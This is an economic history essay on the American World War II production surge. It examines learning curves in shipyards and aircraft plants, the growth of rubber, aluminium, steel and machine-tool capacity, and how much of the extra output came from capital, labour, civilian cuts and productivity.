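### Liberty ships and the learning curve

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship of standard design, and most of the yards that built it were new. The first took about 240 days to build. The average later fell to around 40, and in November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, in a publicity effort that used prefabricated sections. Faster building let each berth turn out more ships. But a shorter building time doesn't necessarily mean fewer hours of work per ship, because a yard can also save days by putting more welders on each hull or assembling large sections elsewhere.

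Economists have mostly studied the labour that went into each ship, which also fell steeply. Their usual description of such a fall is the learning curve. T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, published the first one in 1936, using data on aircraft costs. In its simplest form:

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Here h(n) is the number of hours that the nth unit takes, and b measures how fast the hours fall. Each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of units made so far, multiplies the hours per unit by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts them by 20 per cent, which engineers call an 80 per cent curve. The 100th unit then takes about 23 per cent as many hours as the first, and the 200th about 18 per cent.

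Assembling a Boeing B-17 bomber took more than 140,000 hours of labour in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944, a sevenfold fall. On an 80 per cent curve, a fall that large requires cumulative output to grow more than 400-fold. Boeing had made more than 30 B-17s before 1941, and it and two other companies built a little over 12,000 in total, so even their combined output falls short of a 400-fold increase. Either Boeing learned faster than an 80 per cent curve implies, or something besides experience reduced the hours.

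The formula also implies that learning can speed up growth that has another source but can't sustain exponential growth by itself. If the plant and workforce stay the same and output per hour rises along an 80 per cent curve, output grows in proportion to time raised to the power b/(1 − b), or about 0.47. Each time annual output doubles, the total time since production began has grown 4.3-fold. A plant would therefore double its one-year rate 4.3 years after starting, and double it again after about 18 years. If plant and labour instead grow at a steady rate k, output grows at k/(1 − b), or about one and a half times as fast as they do.

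### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

The shipyards gained experience during the war, but they also installed cranes, welding equipment and prefabrication shops, so a falling curve doesn't show that experience caused the fall. Cumulative output and equipment both rose with time, and an analysis that omits equipment will attribute some of its effect to learning. If output per hour and equipment per worker both double, and capital has the commonly assumed weight of one third in production, the equipment alone accounts for a third of the logarithmic gain in output per hour.

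In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, Thompson (2001) used records from the National Archives to assemble new data on the yards' investment in physical capital and on the quality of the ships. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to whether the calculation included the capital. Ilzetzki, describing the same work, writes that added capital per worker explains a large part of the yards' productivity growth. In the terms used here, some of what earlier writers had called learning was growth in K, the stock of productive capital.

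Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the measured gain by letting quality fall. Some Liberty ships developed serious cracks in their welded hulls. The usual productivity figures count all ships equally, whatever their quality, so a yard that saves hours by welding less carefully appears more productive until its ships need repairs.

Some of the learning was real, and it seems to have lasted. Earlier researchers had reported rapid forgetting in the shipyards, with productivity decaying as workers left. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget*, accounted for changes in the mix of ships being built and found much lower, possibly zero, rates of forgetting.

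Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, studied many kinds of American military products. Costs usually fall as experience grows, and both tend to follow smooth trends, so it is hard to tell whether experience or the passage of time lowers costs. The war helps because demand rose and fell for military reasons, which partly broke the link between experience and time. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that would have continued without it. Together with Thompson's result, this suggests that a simple learning curve fitted to wartime data exaggerates the effect of production experience.

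### Demand and productivity in aircraft plants

The government gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver, so plants that were already productive accumulated more output. In a learning curve, their early advantage would look like a result of experience. Ilzetzki shows that aircraft production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive than others during the preceding year.

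Ilzetzki's data come from monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the army. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 plant-model combinations. Each plant reported the hours of labour in the last plane it delivered that month, including work on sub-assemblies at outside plants. Plants also reported the floor space in use and the hours worked on each shift. Ilzetzki used these figures to calculate labour productivity, measured as planes per hour of labour, and total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

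To separate the effect of demand from the effect of good management, Ilzetzki used changes in the military's needs. If the air forces wanted more fighters, every fighter plant was likely to get more orders, however well it performed. Demand for escort fighters rose, for example, after 60 of 376 American bombers were lost in August 1943 on a raid on Schweinfurt, Germany, which was beyond the range of their escorts. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. Ilzetzki then compared lines with more predicted demand to lines with less, controlling for the month, lasting differences between lines, and each line's output over the previous half year.

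In the appendix to the published version, Ilzetzki (2024) reports that a 1 per cent rise in demand raised both labour productivity and total factor productivity by about 0.5 per cent a year later. The estimate for total factor productivity has a fairly wide 95 per cent range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In the 2023 draft, the estimated effect was closer to a third of a per cent. A simple regression that does not separate cause from effect shows almost no gain, perhaps because officials also steered some orders to less productive plants in places where workers were easier to find.

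Higher demand raised productivity more in plants that were already busy. A 1 per cent rise in demand raised total factor productivity by 0.50 per cent in plants whose utilisation was above the median early in the war, and by 0.27 per cent in those below it. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". The explanation is that overtime and extra shifts become more expensive as a plant approaches its limits, so its managers gain more from a better method than managers who can meet demand by using spare hours.

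Plants near capacity were short of workers and practical hours, but few of their machines ran around the clock. Ilzetzki measured utilisation against a full week of 168 hours with every shift as well staffed as the first. The median plant peaked at 52 per cent of this at the end of 1942, or about 87 hours a week, compared with about 60 in peacetime. High utilisation was also not assigned at random, and the busier plants were about twice as old on average. The gap between busier and less busy plants survives when Ilzetzki allows for age, but the demand prediction is statistically weak in that version of the test.

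Using newspapers and company reports, Ilzetzki also found that nearly half the plants had adopted some mass-production methods by the end of the war. Almost all of these plants had started with high utilisation. They divided the plane into standard sections and moved these along a line in a fixed order. The busier plants also responded to new orders by sending about 10 percentage points more of their work to smaller feeder plants, and they held down absenteeism better than the others. However, many aircraft executives told investigators after the war that subcontracting had been more trouble than it was worth.

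Outsourcing may also inflate the productivity figures a little. The labour count includes hours worked at feeder plants, but the floor-space count appears to cover only the main plant. If so, some of the measured gain came from buildings and machines that the calculation left out, the same kind of mistake Thompson found in research on shipyards.

### Productivity gains and the growth of capacity

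Ilzetzki's totals for the industry can be used to divide its growth after January 1942 roughly between added inputs and higher productivity. Hours worked and floor space both rose about 2.5-fold to their peaks, while the number of planes rose about 3.5-fold. Added labour and plant therefore account for a little over 70 per cent of the logarithmic rise in output, and higher productivity for the rest. If output is measured by weight, productivity rose far more, by roughly 250 per cent, and added inputs account for less than half of the growth. The true share probably lies between these two estimates, because a bomber represents much more output than a trainer, but a plane that weighs ten times as much needn't take ten times the work.

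The median plant's utilisation fell from 1943 onward while output kept rising, so longer hours can't explain the later gains. Productivity gains therefore added to what the plants could make. In the identity Q = K × s × u × a, they raise a, the arms output per unit of capital in use, and they can be as useful to an army as a new factory.

Projecting these gains forward as if they were growth in capital would still be a mistake. Taken literally, Ilzetzki's estimate implies that a factory could double its output with only 41 per cent more labour and plant. But the estimate compares production lines with one another over about a year, in an industry that was just giving up handwork, and a factory can make that change only once. The gains also did not extend to manufacturing as a whole. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity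 across American manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, even as the aircraft factories improved.

The aircraft plants also became better at making aircraft, but this did not reduce the labour and materials needed to build the next aircraft plant. Capital can reproduce faster only if there are improvements in the industries that make it, such as machine tools, metals and construction.

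## Rubber, aluminium, steel and machine tools in the United States

If the American war economy as a whole was multiplying its productive capital, the industries that supplied all the others with metal, rubber, electricity and machine tools should have grown. They grew at very different rates. Between 1941 and 1944, yearly output of synthetic rubber rose 90-fold, while steel output rose 8 per cent.

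The table below compares these industries with munitions as a whole. The machine-tool figures come from press reports and a later historical study. Most of the other figures come from the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). Each doubling time assumes steady growth between the two dates.

| Quantity | Early figure | Figure at or near the peak | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
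| Yearly output of synthetic rubber | 8,400 long tons (1941) | 753,000 long tons (1944) | 90-fold | 5.5 months |
| Yearly output of magnesium | about 7 million lb (1939) | 340 million lb (1944) | nearly 50-fold | 11 months |
| Yearly output of munitions, at constant prices | $8.5 billion (1941) | $61.3 billion (1944) | 7.2-fold | 13 months |
| Yearly rate of machine-tool shipments | $200 million (1939) | $1.2 billion (1942–43) | 6-fold | 16 months |
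| Yearly output of aluminium | 327 million lb (1939) | 1.8 billion lb (1943) | 5.5-fold | 20 months |
| Yearly output of electricity | about 130 billion kWh (1939) | 231 billion kWh (1944) | 1.8-fold | 6 years |
| Stock of machine tools in place | 896,000 (start of 1940) | 1,518,000 (end of 1944) | 1.7-fold | 6.6 years |
| Yearly output of steel | about 67 million tons (1940) | 89 million tons (1944) | 1.3-fold | 10 years |

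Of these figures, only the one for machine tools in place measures a stock of capital. Fuller use of existing plants raised some of the others, notably those for steel and electricity, but rubber and aluminium production could not have grown as it did without new plants.

### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan overran the Southeast Asian plantations that had supplied 97 per cent of America's rubber. The United States had used 781,000 long tons (of 2,240 pounds each) of natural rubber in 1941 and made about 1 per cent as much synthetic rubber. In response to the loss, the government spent about $700 million on 51 plants for a synthetic rubber programme (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*).

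The programme drew heavily on existing knowledge. Standard Oil of New Jersey held American rights to a German synthetic rubber through a patent exchange, and the tyre makers Goodrich and Goodyear had experimented with their own versions. The chosen rubber combined three parts of butadiene, a gas, with one part of styrene, which chemical companies already sold. Butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing production to divert, and the plants that made it took about half of the government's investment.

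Butadiene could be made from oil or alcohol, and other industries already produced the raw materials for both routes. Refineries had suitable by-products, and American farms had built up large grain surpluses during the Depression. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee, appointed by President Roosevelt, recommended converting some refinery equipment to make another 100,000 tons of butadiene a year. But most of the programme's capacity was new, and other industries supplied its boilers, pumps, valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel.

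The alcohol plants were simpler and started sooner. Union Carbide worked out a process within six months of a request in August 1940, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. A year after the request, the government authorised a plant at Institute, West Virginia, to make 10,000 tons of butadiene a year, and before the end of 1941 it raised the planned capacity to 80,000 tons. The three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and soon exceeded their rated capacity, while the three largest oil-based plants opened only in 1944 and ran below theirs. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied three-quarters of all the butadiene made.

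Denain and Rivière note that it took four years to build this industry from near zero, even with massive government funding. At least a year of that was political delay. Standard Oil had a plan ready in November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, cancelled it three months later as too expensive. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had begun to build a butadiene plant. The alcohol plants opened less than two years after the attack and the largest oil-based ones more than two years after it, which is closer to how fast engineers could build such an industry from scratch.

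Until the plants opened, the country relied largely on stored rubber. The stockpile of natural rubber peaked at 634,000 long tons in April 1942, as the last ships arrived from Asia, and fell to about 94,000 by the end of 1944. Total rubber use, natural and synthetic, halved to 394,000 tons in 1942 and was 489,000 in 1943. Synthetic output in those two years equalled only 29 per cent of the rubber used. Officials rationed petrol nationwide and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, mainly to save tyres, since petrol was plentiful. The shortage also reduced the supply of scrap rubber, because drivers who couldn't get new tyres kept their old ones.

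Manufacturers still needed natural rubber after the synthetic plants were built. They had to blend some into almost every product, and airplane tyres took little or no synthetic. Mixing the two kinds needed up to a third more labour than working with natural rubber alone. From January to August 1944, a shortage of milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind the older factories could turn into goods, and stocks of synthetic they couldn't use piled up. Field calculates that the government could have bought and stored an equal amount of natural rubber before the war for about $780 million, compared with about $2.2 billion to build the synthetic plants and run them for two years.

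Although synthetic rubber output rose 90-fold, Americans used less rubber in 1944 (711,000 long tons) than in 1941. Synthetic production went from about 1 per cent to 96 per cent of the country's 1941 rubber use. No industry can repeat such a rise once its product has replaced the rival one, in this case natural rubber. Another 90-fold increase would have meant making almost 68 million tons a year.

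### Aluminium and the electricity to make it

According to Albion Alumni's *Aluminum*, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the country's only aluminium producer in 1938, and its four smelting plants could make 300 million pounds a year. By 1941 the aircraft programme needed far more. Time reported that Alcoa would build three government-owned plants with a capacity of 340 million pounds, adding 40 per cent to everything already built or under construction. This implies an earlier total of about 850 million pounds. Time's *Famine to Feast* later put production at a yearly rate of 2.1 billion pounds and government spending on the expansion at $500 million. If that rate was close to peak capacity, capacity rose sevenfold in five years, doubling about every 21 months.

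Output figures give a similar result. The War Production Board reports 1.8 billion pounds for 1943 in its text but nearly 2.4 billion in the data for a chart. The higher figure may include remelted scrap. Using that figure, annual output would have doubled about every 17 months between 1939 and 1943.

The new smelters started production quickly in large part because others had already built or begun the dams that powered them. Making a ton of aluminium took 20,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At this rate, the industry used about 2.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 1939 and 8 per cent in 1943, and its growth took about a sixth of all the electricity added between those years. Builders therefore put smelters where power was available, notably near the federal dams in the Tennessee Valley and on the Columbia River. Time's *More Aluminum* noted in 1941 that Alcoa's additional plants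 depended heavily on government electricity from these two regions.

Aluminium production could not have kept doubling every 20 months for long. Three more doublings would have required 65 per cent of all the electricity generated in 1943, and a fourth, less than seven years away, would have required more than all of it. The power industry would have had to start growing almost as fast as aluminium production well before then.

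Falling demand ended the expansion first. Aircraft makers cut their schedules in late 1943, and during 1944 the aluminium industry closed about half of its ingot capacity, keeping most of the closed capacity on standby. Magnesium, which went into incendiary bombs, followed the same course on a smaller scale. Producers made 42 million pounds in January 1944 and scheduled about 7.5 million a month for 1945.

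### Steel and electric power

Steel output rose by a third between 1940 and 1944, but most of the rise came in the first year. Mills made about 67 million tons in 1940 and 83 million in 1941, roughly 24 per cent more. Companies could hardly have built that many furnaces in a year, so they must mainly have restarted idle ones. From 1941 to 1944 output grew by only 8 per cent, a rate that would double it in about 26 years. Capacity grew somewhat more than output, because officials did not use several steel facilities that were ready at the beginning of 1944.

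Arms output rose more than sevenfold over the same three years, so the additional weapons could not have depended on a similar increase in steel. Much of the steel was converted from civilian to military use. In 1944 the armed forces and the merchant shipbuilding programme received 55 per cent of the country's carbon steel and 75 per cent of its alloy steel. This conversion could not have continued much longer at the rate of the early war years.

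Although steel grew by only a small percentage from 1941 to 1944, this raised annual output by about 7 million tons, roughly ten times the 0.7 million tons added by aluminium's entire expansion from 1939 to 1943.

Electricity output grew by nearly 80 per cent in five years, much faster than steel, but part of this growth also came from using existing equipment harder. Before the war, power companies did maintenance in the summer, when demand dropped. During the war, demand stayed up through the summer and repairs fell behind. The government also kept clocks ahead all year, and the War Production Board estimated that returning to standard time would require another million kilowatts of generating capacity. Some of the new investment authorised in 1944 was meant to let companies take overworked equipment out of service for repair. At the wartime rate, output would double in about six years,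 so generating capacity, which grew more slowly, must have taken longer.

### Machine tools

Of all wartime products, machine tools come closest to capital that reproduces itself. Time's *Booming Tools* observed that they make all other machines and "can also reproduce themselves". A lathe can cut the parts of another lathe, but it needs castings, an electric motor, bearings and a skilled operator to be supplied. The machine-tool industry therefore made its own most important equipment but was far from producing all its own inputs.

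The machine tool industry was small when the war began, having shipped about $100 million of tools a year from 1929 to 1938 and $200 million in 1939. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the builders' association's figures as $450 million for 1940 and $775 million for 1941, with $1.5 billion expected for 1942. Foreign orders drove much of the early growth. Exports normally took 20 to 25 per cent of output, but Time reported an early wartime guess of nearly half. The industry's workforce grew from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941, so the value of deliveries rose much faster than employment. Longer hours and higher prices probably explain some of the difference.

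Machine tools were the first American industry that people called a bottleneck. Every new arms plant needed them at once, and toolmakers kept supplying civilian customers, including carmakers preparing new models, until officials asked them to stop in March 1941. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that the industry was delivering $100 million a month by Pearl Harbor, and that the War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942. Shipments averaged $100 million a month from April 1942 to June 1943, so the industry seems to have fallen well short of that target.

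A shortage of machine tools delayed weapons deliveries long afterwards. *Tooling up for 44-54?* traced this delay in 1942. Soldiers were then using weapons made six months earlier, in factories that had opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered in late 1940. Tools built in 1942 would thus yield weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944. The article already expressed concern that the machine tool industry was doing ten normal years' work in one, and that the war might end just as these tools came into full use.

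Toolmakers had reason to worry, because demand for a capital good depends on how fast its users are growing. Suppose that machine tools last 20 years and that factories need 1.5 million of them. Once the factories have that many, they need only 75,000 replacements a year. Shipments of $1.2 billion a year, at an average price of about $5,500, come to about 218,000 machines. Orders would therefore fall by about two-thirds once the factories were fully equipped, even if arms production stayed at its peak. The timing fits this pattern. Shipments were highest in 1942 and early 1943, spending on war construction fell by three-quarters between 1942 and 1944, and munitions output peaked after both. By the summer of 1944, the government was letting toolmakers accept civilian orders without a priority rating.

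### The national stock of machine tools

The best evidence on the growth of this capital comes from two sets of surveys. The engineering magazine *American Machinist* surveyed metalworking firms every five years and scaled up the replies by the number of workers in each industry. German statisticians counted 174 types of machine in 27 branches of metalworking. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, matched the two sets of categories as closely as they could.

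| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools in 1930 | 1,048,000 | 702,000 |
| Machine tools in 1940 (US) and 1938 (Germany) | 941,000 | 990,000 |
| Machine tools in January 1945 | 1,518,000 | 1,565,000 |
| Metalworking output in 1944 (1929 = 100) | 382 | 325 |

The American stock of machine tools had shrunk during the Depression, so part of its wartime growth replaced what the country had lost. On the matched count, the stock grew by 61 per cent in five years, a doubling time of 7.2 years. (A slightly lower 1940 figure of 896,000, from the same source, gives 6.6 years.) Metalworking output rose 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling about every 27 months. The stock of machine tools therefore grew about a third as fast as metalworking output.

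A simple count treats a cheap bench lathe and a large automatic machine as equals. When Ristuccia and Tooze weight the tools by 1942 American prices, the American stock grows by 86 per cent and the doubling time falls to 5.6 years. Some categories grew much faster. The number of thread grinders rose almost eightfold between 1940 and 1945 to 5,900, doubling every 20 months, and centreless grinders, which finish engine parts at high speed, rose nearly fivefold. Ristuccia and Tooze call these and similar types bottleneck tools, because arms output could not have grown without them. American firms evidently spent their money on the machines they lacked and used their ordinary lathes and presses more intensively.

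At its peak, the machine tool industry could have enlarged the country's stock of machines faster than it did on average. It shipped 218,000 machines a year, about a sixth of the number in place at the time. If the United States had exported and scrapped none, and the stock had kept growing by a sixth each year, it would have doubled in about four and a half years. This estimate is rough because the price data don't cover all kinds of tool. It also counts only tools, and doubling a country's plant would require buildings, power stations and mines as well.

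Germany started enlarging its stock of machine tools earlier than the United States and had slightly more of them both before the war and at its end. The German stock grew by 58 per cent from May 1938 to January 1945, a rate that would double it in about ten years. American investigators who examined German industry after the war thought that firms had hoarded general-purpose machines to protect themselves against inflation. Ristuccia and Tooze accept that some firms may have done so, but they show that the growth came from new purchases, many of them modern mass-production tools. By 1945 Germany had 47 per cent more machine tools per metalworker than the United States.

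Despite all this machinery, Germany produced far less weaponry than the United States. The War Production Board estimated that in 1944 the United States made $43.5 billion of combat munitions and all the Axis countries together made $27 billion. American output per worker in metalworking had been at least twice Germany's before the war, and the gap did not close. German factories were also bombed and relied heavily on forced labourers, whom the regime starved and brutalised. The number of machines a country has is therefore a poor guide to its weapons output, and vice versa.

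Ristuccia and Tooze also divide the growth of metalworking from 1929 to 1944 among its causes, assuming weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Additional machine tools account for 3 to 6 per cent of the growth in the United States and about 15 per cent in Germany. Labour accounts for a third or more in both countries. The remainder, just under two-thirds in the United States and almost half in Germany, is higher total factor productivity. But they measure capital by the number of machines, not the hours the machines ran, so any extra output from running a second shift on the same lathe is counted partly as higher productivity. In the identity, part of their productivity growth therefore belongs to u, the utilisation of capital, and only the rest to a, the output per unit of capital in use.

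### Why the small industries grew faster

A simple limit shows the advantage of starting small, which also helped the aircraft industry. Let w be an industry's share of the nation's capital and i the new capital the whole economy can make in a year, as a fraction of its existing capital. Even if the industry received all the new capital, its own capital could grow by at most i/w that year. If i is 5 per cent, an industry with half of one per cent of the nation's capital could grow to eleven times its size in a year. An industry with 5 per cent could double, and one with 20 per cent could grow by a quarter. For the economy as a whole, w is 1, so it can grow by only 5 per cent a year and would take 14 years to double.

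The synthetic rubber plants show that a very fast expansion can cost a large economy little. They cost $700 million, just over 1 per cent of the value of the munitions made in 1944. But in a self-reproducing economy that keeps its proportions, steel, power and machine tools have to double as often as everything else, so the growth rate of synthetic rubber or thread grinders reveals very little about how fast the whole economy could grow.

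The slow growth of steel is also a poor estimate of how fast productive capital can reproduce itself, because the United States didn't try to double its steel industry. Taking steel from civilians was quicker, and the army wanted weapons before the war ended. A planner who wanted the most capital after 20 years would have sent far more steel into new mills, power stations and toolmakers' shops, and far less into tanks and ships. Electricity, machine tools and steel had doubling times of six to ten years while the country was using most of its growing output to fight. It could probably have reproduced its capital faster, though the wartime figures don't show by how much.

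## Where the extra output of the American war economy came from

American munitions output rose 7.2-fold between 1941 and 1944, while the economy grew by only 22 per cent. The War Production Board divided gross national product (GNP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, into war output and everything else. War output includes soldiers' pay and military construction as well as weapons. The figures below are in billions of dollars at 1939 prices.

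| Year | Total output | War output | Non-war output | War share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 111 | 10 | 101 | 9% |
| 1942 | 121 | 36 | 85 | 30% |
| 1943 | 132 | 53 | 79 | 40% |
| 1944 | 135 | 54 | 81 | 40% |

War output rose by $44 billion over these three years. Non-war output fell by $20 billion and total output grew by $24 billion, so cuts in non-war output supplied about 45 per cent of the increase and growth supplied the rest. Most of the cuts came early, supplying $16 billion of the $26 billion increase in 1942 but only $6 billion of the $17 billion in 1943.

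The answer changes if the count starts in 1939. Real GNP was 52 per cent higher in 1944 than in 1939, so it must have been about $89 billion in 1939, nearly all of it civilian. Non-war output therefore fell by at most $8 billion between 1939 and 1944, equal to 15 per cent of 1944 war output. The two results differ because the country was still recovering from the Depression between 1939 and 1941, and civilian output rose by at least $12 billion before the war reduced it. A plant that reopened in 1940 to make refrigerators and switched to shell cases in 1942 counts as idle capacity from a 1939 base but as conversion from a 1941 base.

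There is a good case for measuring the surge from 1941, because by Pearl Harbor the United States had done barely 5 per cent of its real defence spending for 1940 to 1945 (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). A forecaster who wants to know how much slack the surge used up should also look at 1939.

Arms output grew far faster than the economy, whichever starting year is used. Real GNP grew fast enough to double every 8 years from 1939 to 1944, or every 11 years from 1941 to 1944. Manufacturing grew at a rate between those of arms output and GNP. By common estimates, industrial output rose two- to threefold from 1939 to 1944, doubling every three to five years. The uncertainty is large because, as Field points out, the Federal Reserve calculated more than half of its 1944 production index from hours worked, then added an assumed gain in productivity.

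### More workers and longer hours

The American labour force, including the armed forces, grew from 55.7 million people in 1941 to 64.0 million in 1944, while unemployment fell from 5.0 million to 0.8 million. These changes supplied 12.5 million more people, but the armed forces took nearly 10 million of them. Civilian employment therefore rose by only 2.7 million, or about 5 per cent. Manufacturing, mining and construction together gained 3.3 million workers by 1943, then lost almost half of that gain in 1944.

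The number of people at work, including soldiers, rose by 25 per cent in those three years, slightly more than real GNP did. So the growth in the official figures can be explained without any rise in output per person. The comparison is crude because national accountants value a soldier's work at the soldier's pay, but it shows how much of the growth came from putting more people to work.

Many of the new workers were women, teenagers, older men and people with disabilities. Women held 16.4 million jobs outside farming in 1944, a record. Field writes in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (2017) that women's participation in the labour force rose by half during the war and that most of the rise disappeared soon after.

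The reserve of unemployed people was larger in 1940, though estimates of its size differ. Field uses a series that puts unemployment close to 15 per cent in 1940 and just under 10 per cent in 1941. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, cites one that puts it at 10.9 per cent in May 1940 and 1.5 per cent in August 1945.

Longer hours accounted for less of the extra output. The War Production Board examined plants that had tried a ten-hour day and found that absences, illness and accidents increased while the extra hours produced less and less. It concluded that 48 hours a week was the best schedule most industries could sustain. Raising the average manufacturing week from its 1941 level of 40.6 hours to 48 would have increased each worker's labour by 18 per cent.

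By 1944 employers had few people left to hire. The army had drafted so many of the workers who made its equipment that it was sending some soldiers home on furlough to work in mines and factories.

### Idle plant

The Depression had left a great deal of equipment idle. Manufacturing output fell by half between 1929 and 1933 while the capital stock shrank only a little, according to Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023). Output then doubled between 1938 and 1941, so much of the idle plant was already back in use when the United States entered the war.

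Factories could still run for more hours. In the metal-products industries, average utilisation in the spring of 1943 was nearly twice its prewar level, and late in 1944 it was still about two-thirds above that level. Other industries had smaller but substantial increases. Railways used each freight car for 53 per cent more hours a year in 1940–44 than in 1934–39, and cotton mills ran their spindles for about two-thirds more hours.

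The War Production Board's statisticians estimated in 1945 that fuller use of existing facilities had added nearly as much to industrial output as new facilities had. Fuller use mattered most in 1940 and 1941, and new facilities mattered more in 1943 and 1944. The estimate is probably the most direct evidence on the question, although it covers only industry and compares only these two sources.

Running machines harder also wore them out faster, while repairs and replacements fell below normal, so some of the extra output was gained by reducing later output. During the three peak years of the war, for example, trucking firms obtained fewer than a tenth of the new vehicles they would normally have needed, and they carried heavier loads each year.

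### What civilians gave up

Civilians gave up mainly new capital and durable goods. The War Production Board estimates that consumer spending, in 1939 prices, fell only 2 per cent, from $69.7 billion in 1941 to $68.3 billion in 1944. Spending on durable goods such as cars and refrigerators fell by 62 per cent, but people spent about the same on food and clothing and slightly more on services. The fall in consumer spending thus accounts for only about $1.4 billion of the $20 billion cut in non-war output.

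Rockoff reports a similar pattern in later statistics, in which real consumption was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. But consumers may not have been that well off, because many durable goods were unavailable at any price, and price controls hid inflation that showed up as shortages or poorer quality. An article from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) adjusted Canada's accounts for price controls and removed war spending, and the results suggest that Canadian living standards fell during the war.

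Private investment fell much more steeply, from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $6.1 billion in 1943, not adjusted for inflation. Investment in 1943 was $4 billion short of what was needed to replace worn-out capital. Builders started 619,500 homes in 1941 and 138,700 in 1944, according to Field's figures, quoted by Conversable Economist. Governments also neglected roads, bridges, water systems and hydroelectric dams. This public capital grew by 4.17 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941 but only 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948.

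Much of American conversion therefore consisted of shifting steel and construction workers from civilian investment to war uses. Some of this steel and labor went into new war plants, but much of it went into weapons and army camps, which could not be used to produce anything else. Such a shift raises arms output quickly but slows the growth of productive capital for as long as it lasts.

### New plant and who paid for it

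The War Production Board counted $62.8 billion of spending on new facilities from 1941 to 1944. The federal government paid for about half of this, and for nearly two-thirds in 1942 and 1943. Spending was highest in 1942, at $21.8 billion, and fell to $9.3 billion in 1944, by which time many plants ordered up to two years earlier were operating. The $62.8 billion covers much more than factories. In 1944 the largest construction items were roads, housing, schools, hospitals and similar facilities.

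By a narrower count, the government spent $17.2 billion on industrial plant and equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945, 71 per cent of it on metals and metal products. More than $9 billion, or roughly half, came through the Defense Plant Corporation. By the end of the war, its investments covered 96 per cent of the country's synthetic rubber capacity, 90 per cent of magnesium, 71 per cent of aircraft and engines, and 58 per cent of aluminium. Field cites an estimate that the government owned between 15 and 25 per cent of all American manufacturing capacity.

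The national accounts show a far larger figure for government investment, $99.4 billion net of depreciation from 1942 to 1945. Most of it is not productive capital, because official statisticians also count warships, bombers and army bases as investment. Treating the whole figure as growth in the country's productive capital would count the weapons twice, as output and as the means of producing it.

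### The capital missing from the statistics

For many years, the standard statistics made the opposite error with factories. In *$45 Billion of U.S. Private Investment Has Been Mislaid* (1969), the economist Robert Gordon showed that statisticians counted the output of government-owned, privately operated plants as private output, but left the plants out of private capital because the government had paid for them. Private industry thus appeared to have produced an enormous amount with hardly any new equipment.

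Gordon's $45 billion was the government's total spending on such plant from 1940 to 1965, at 1958 prices. Over 60 per cent of the money was spent from 1940 to 1945. The Commerce Department later published estimates that included this capital. They cover nonfarm business capital after depreciation, in billions of dollars at 1958 prices.

| Year | Privately owned | Government-owned, privately operated | Total |
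|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 192 | 1 | 193 |
| 1941 | 196 | 6 | 202 |
| 1943 | 182 | 37 | 219 |
| 1944 | 179 | 45 | 224 |
| 1945 | 182 | 50 | 232 |
| 1950 | 252 | 18 | 270 |

Business capital fell by 5 per cent between 1940 and 1945 if the government plants are excluded, but rose by 20 per cent if they are included. Even at that rate, the stock would take about 19 years to double. The true growth was probably slower, since the estimates assume normal rates of wear. Deducting $10 billion for the effects of double shifts and missed repairs would reduce the rise to 15 per cent and lengthen the doubling time to about 25 years.

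Manufacturing capital grew faster because it received about nine-tenths of the government's industrial investment. Field used Gordon's figures to calculate that government plant equalled 8 per cent of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. If the private part stayed constant, the total rose by 39 per cent in three years and at that rate would have doubled in about 6 years. If the private part shrank as fast as private business capital in general, the total rose by 27 per cent and would have doubled in about 9 years. The country's stock of machine tools grew at a similar pace.

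Some of this capital was useful only briefly. Tank and aircraft makers scrapped most of their single-purpose tools when the war ended, according to Field. The government sold many kinds of war plants cheaply, often to a single bidder. Some plants were awkward to run in peacetime because their buildings had been spread far apart as a precaution against bombing. The aluminium and synthetic rubber plants and two long oil pipelines kept more of their value.

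### Did productivity rise or fall?

Economists usually credit productivity with any growth in output that capital and labour do not explain, but they disagree about whether productivity in wartime manufacturing rose at all. Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that wartime investment and experience permanently raised American productivity. His best-known examples are the falling costs of ships and aircraft, and he generalised from these to all of manufacturing. He thought companies kept what they had learned because "people do not forget".

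Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, finds the reverse. Manufacturing's total factor productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945, faster than the 3.7 per cent a year up to 1944. Over the longer period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4 per cent a year. The calculation subtracts the weighted growth of inputs from the growth of output:

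productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

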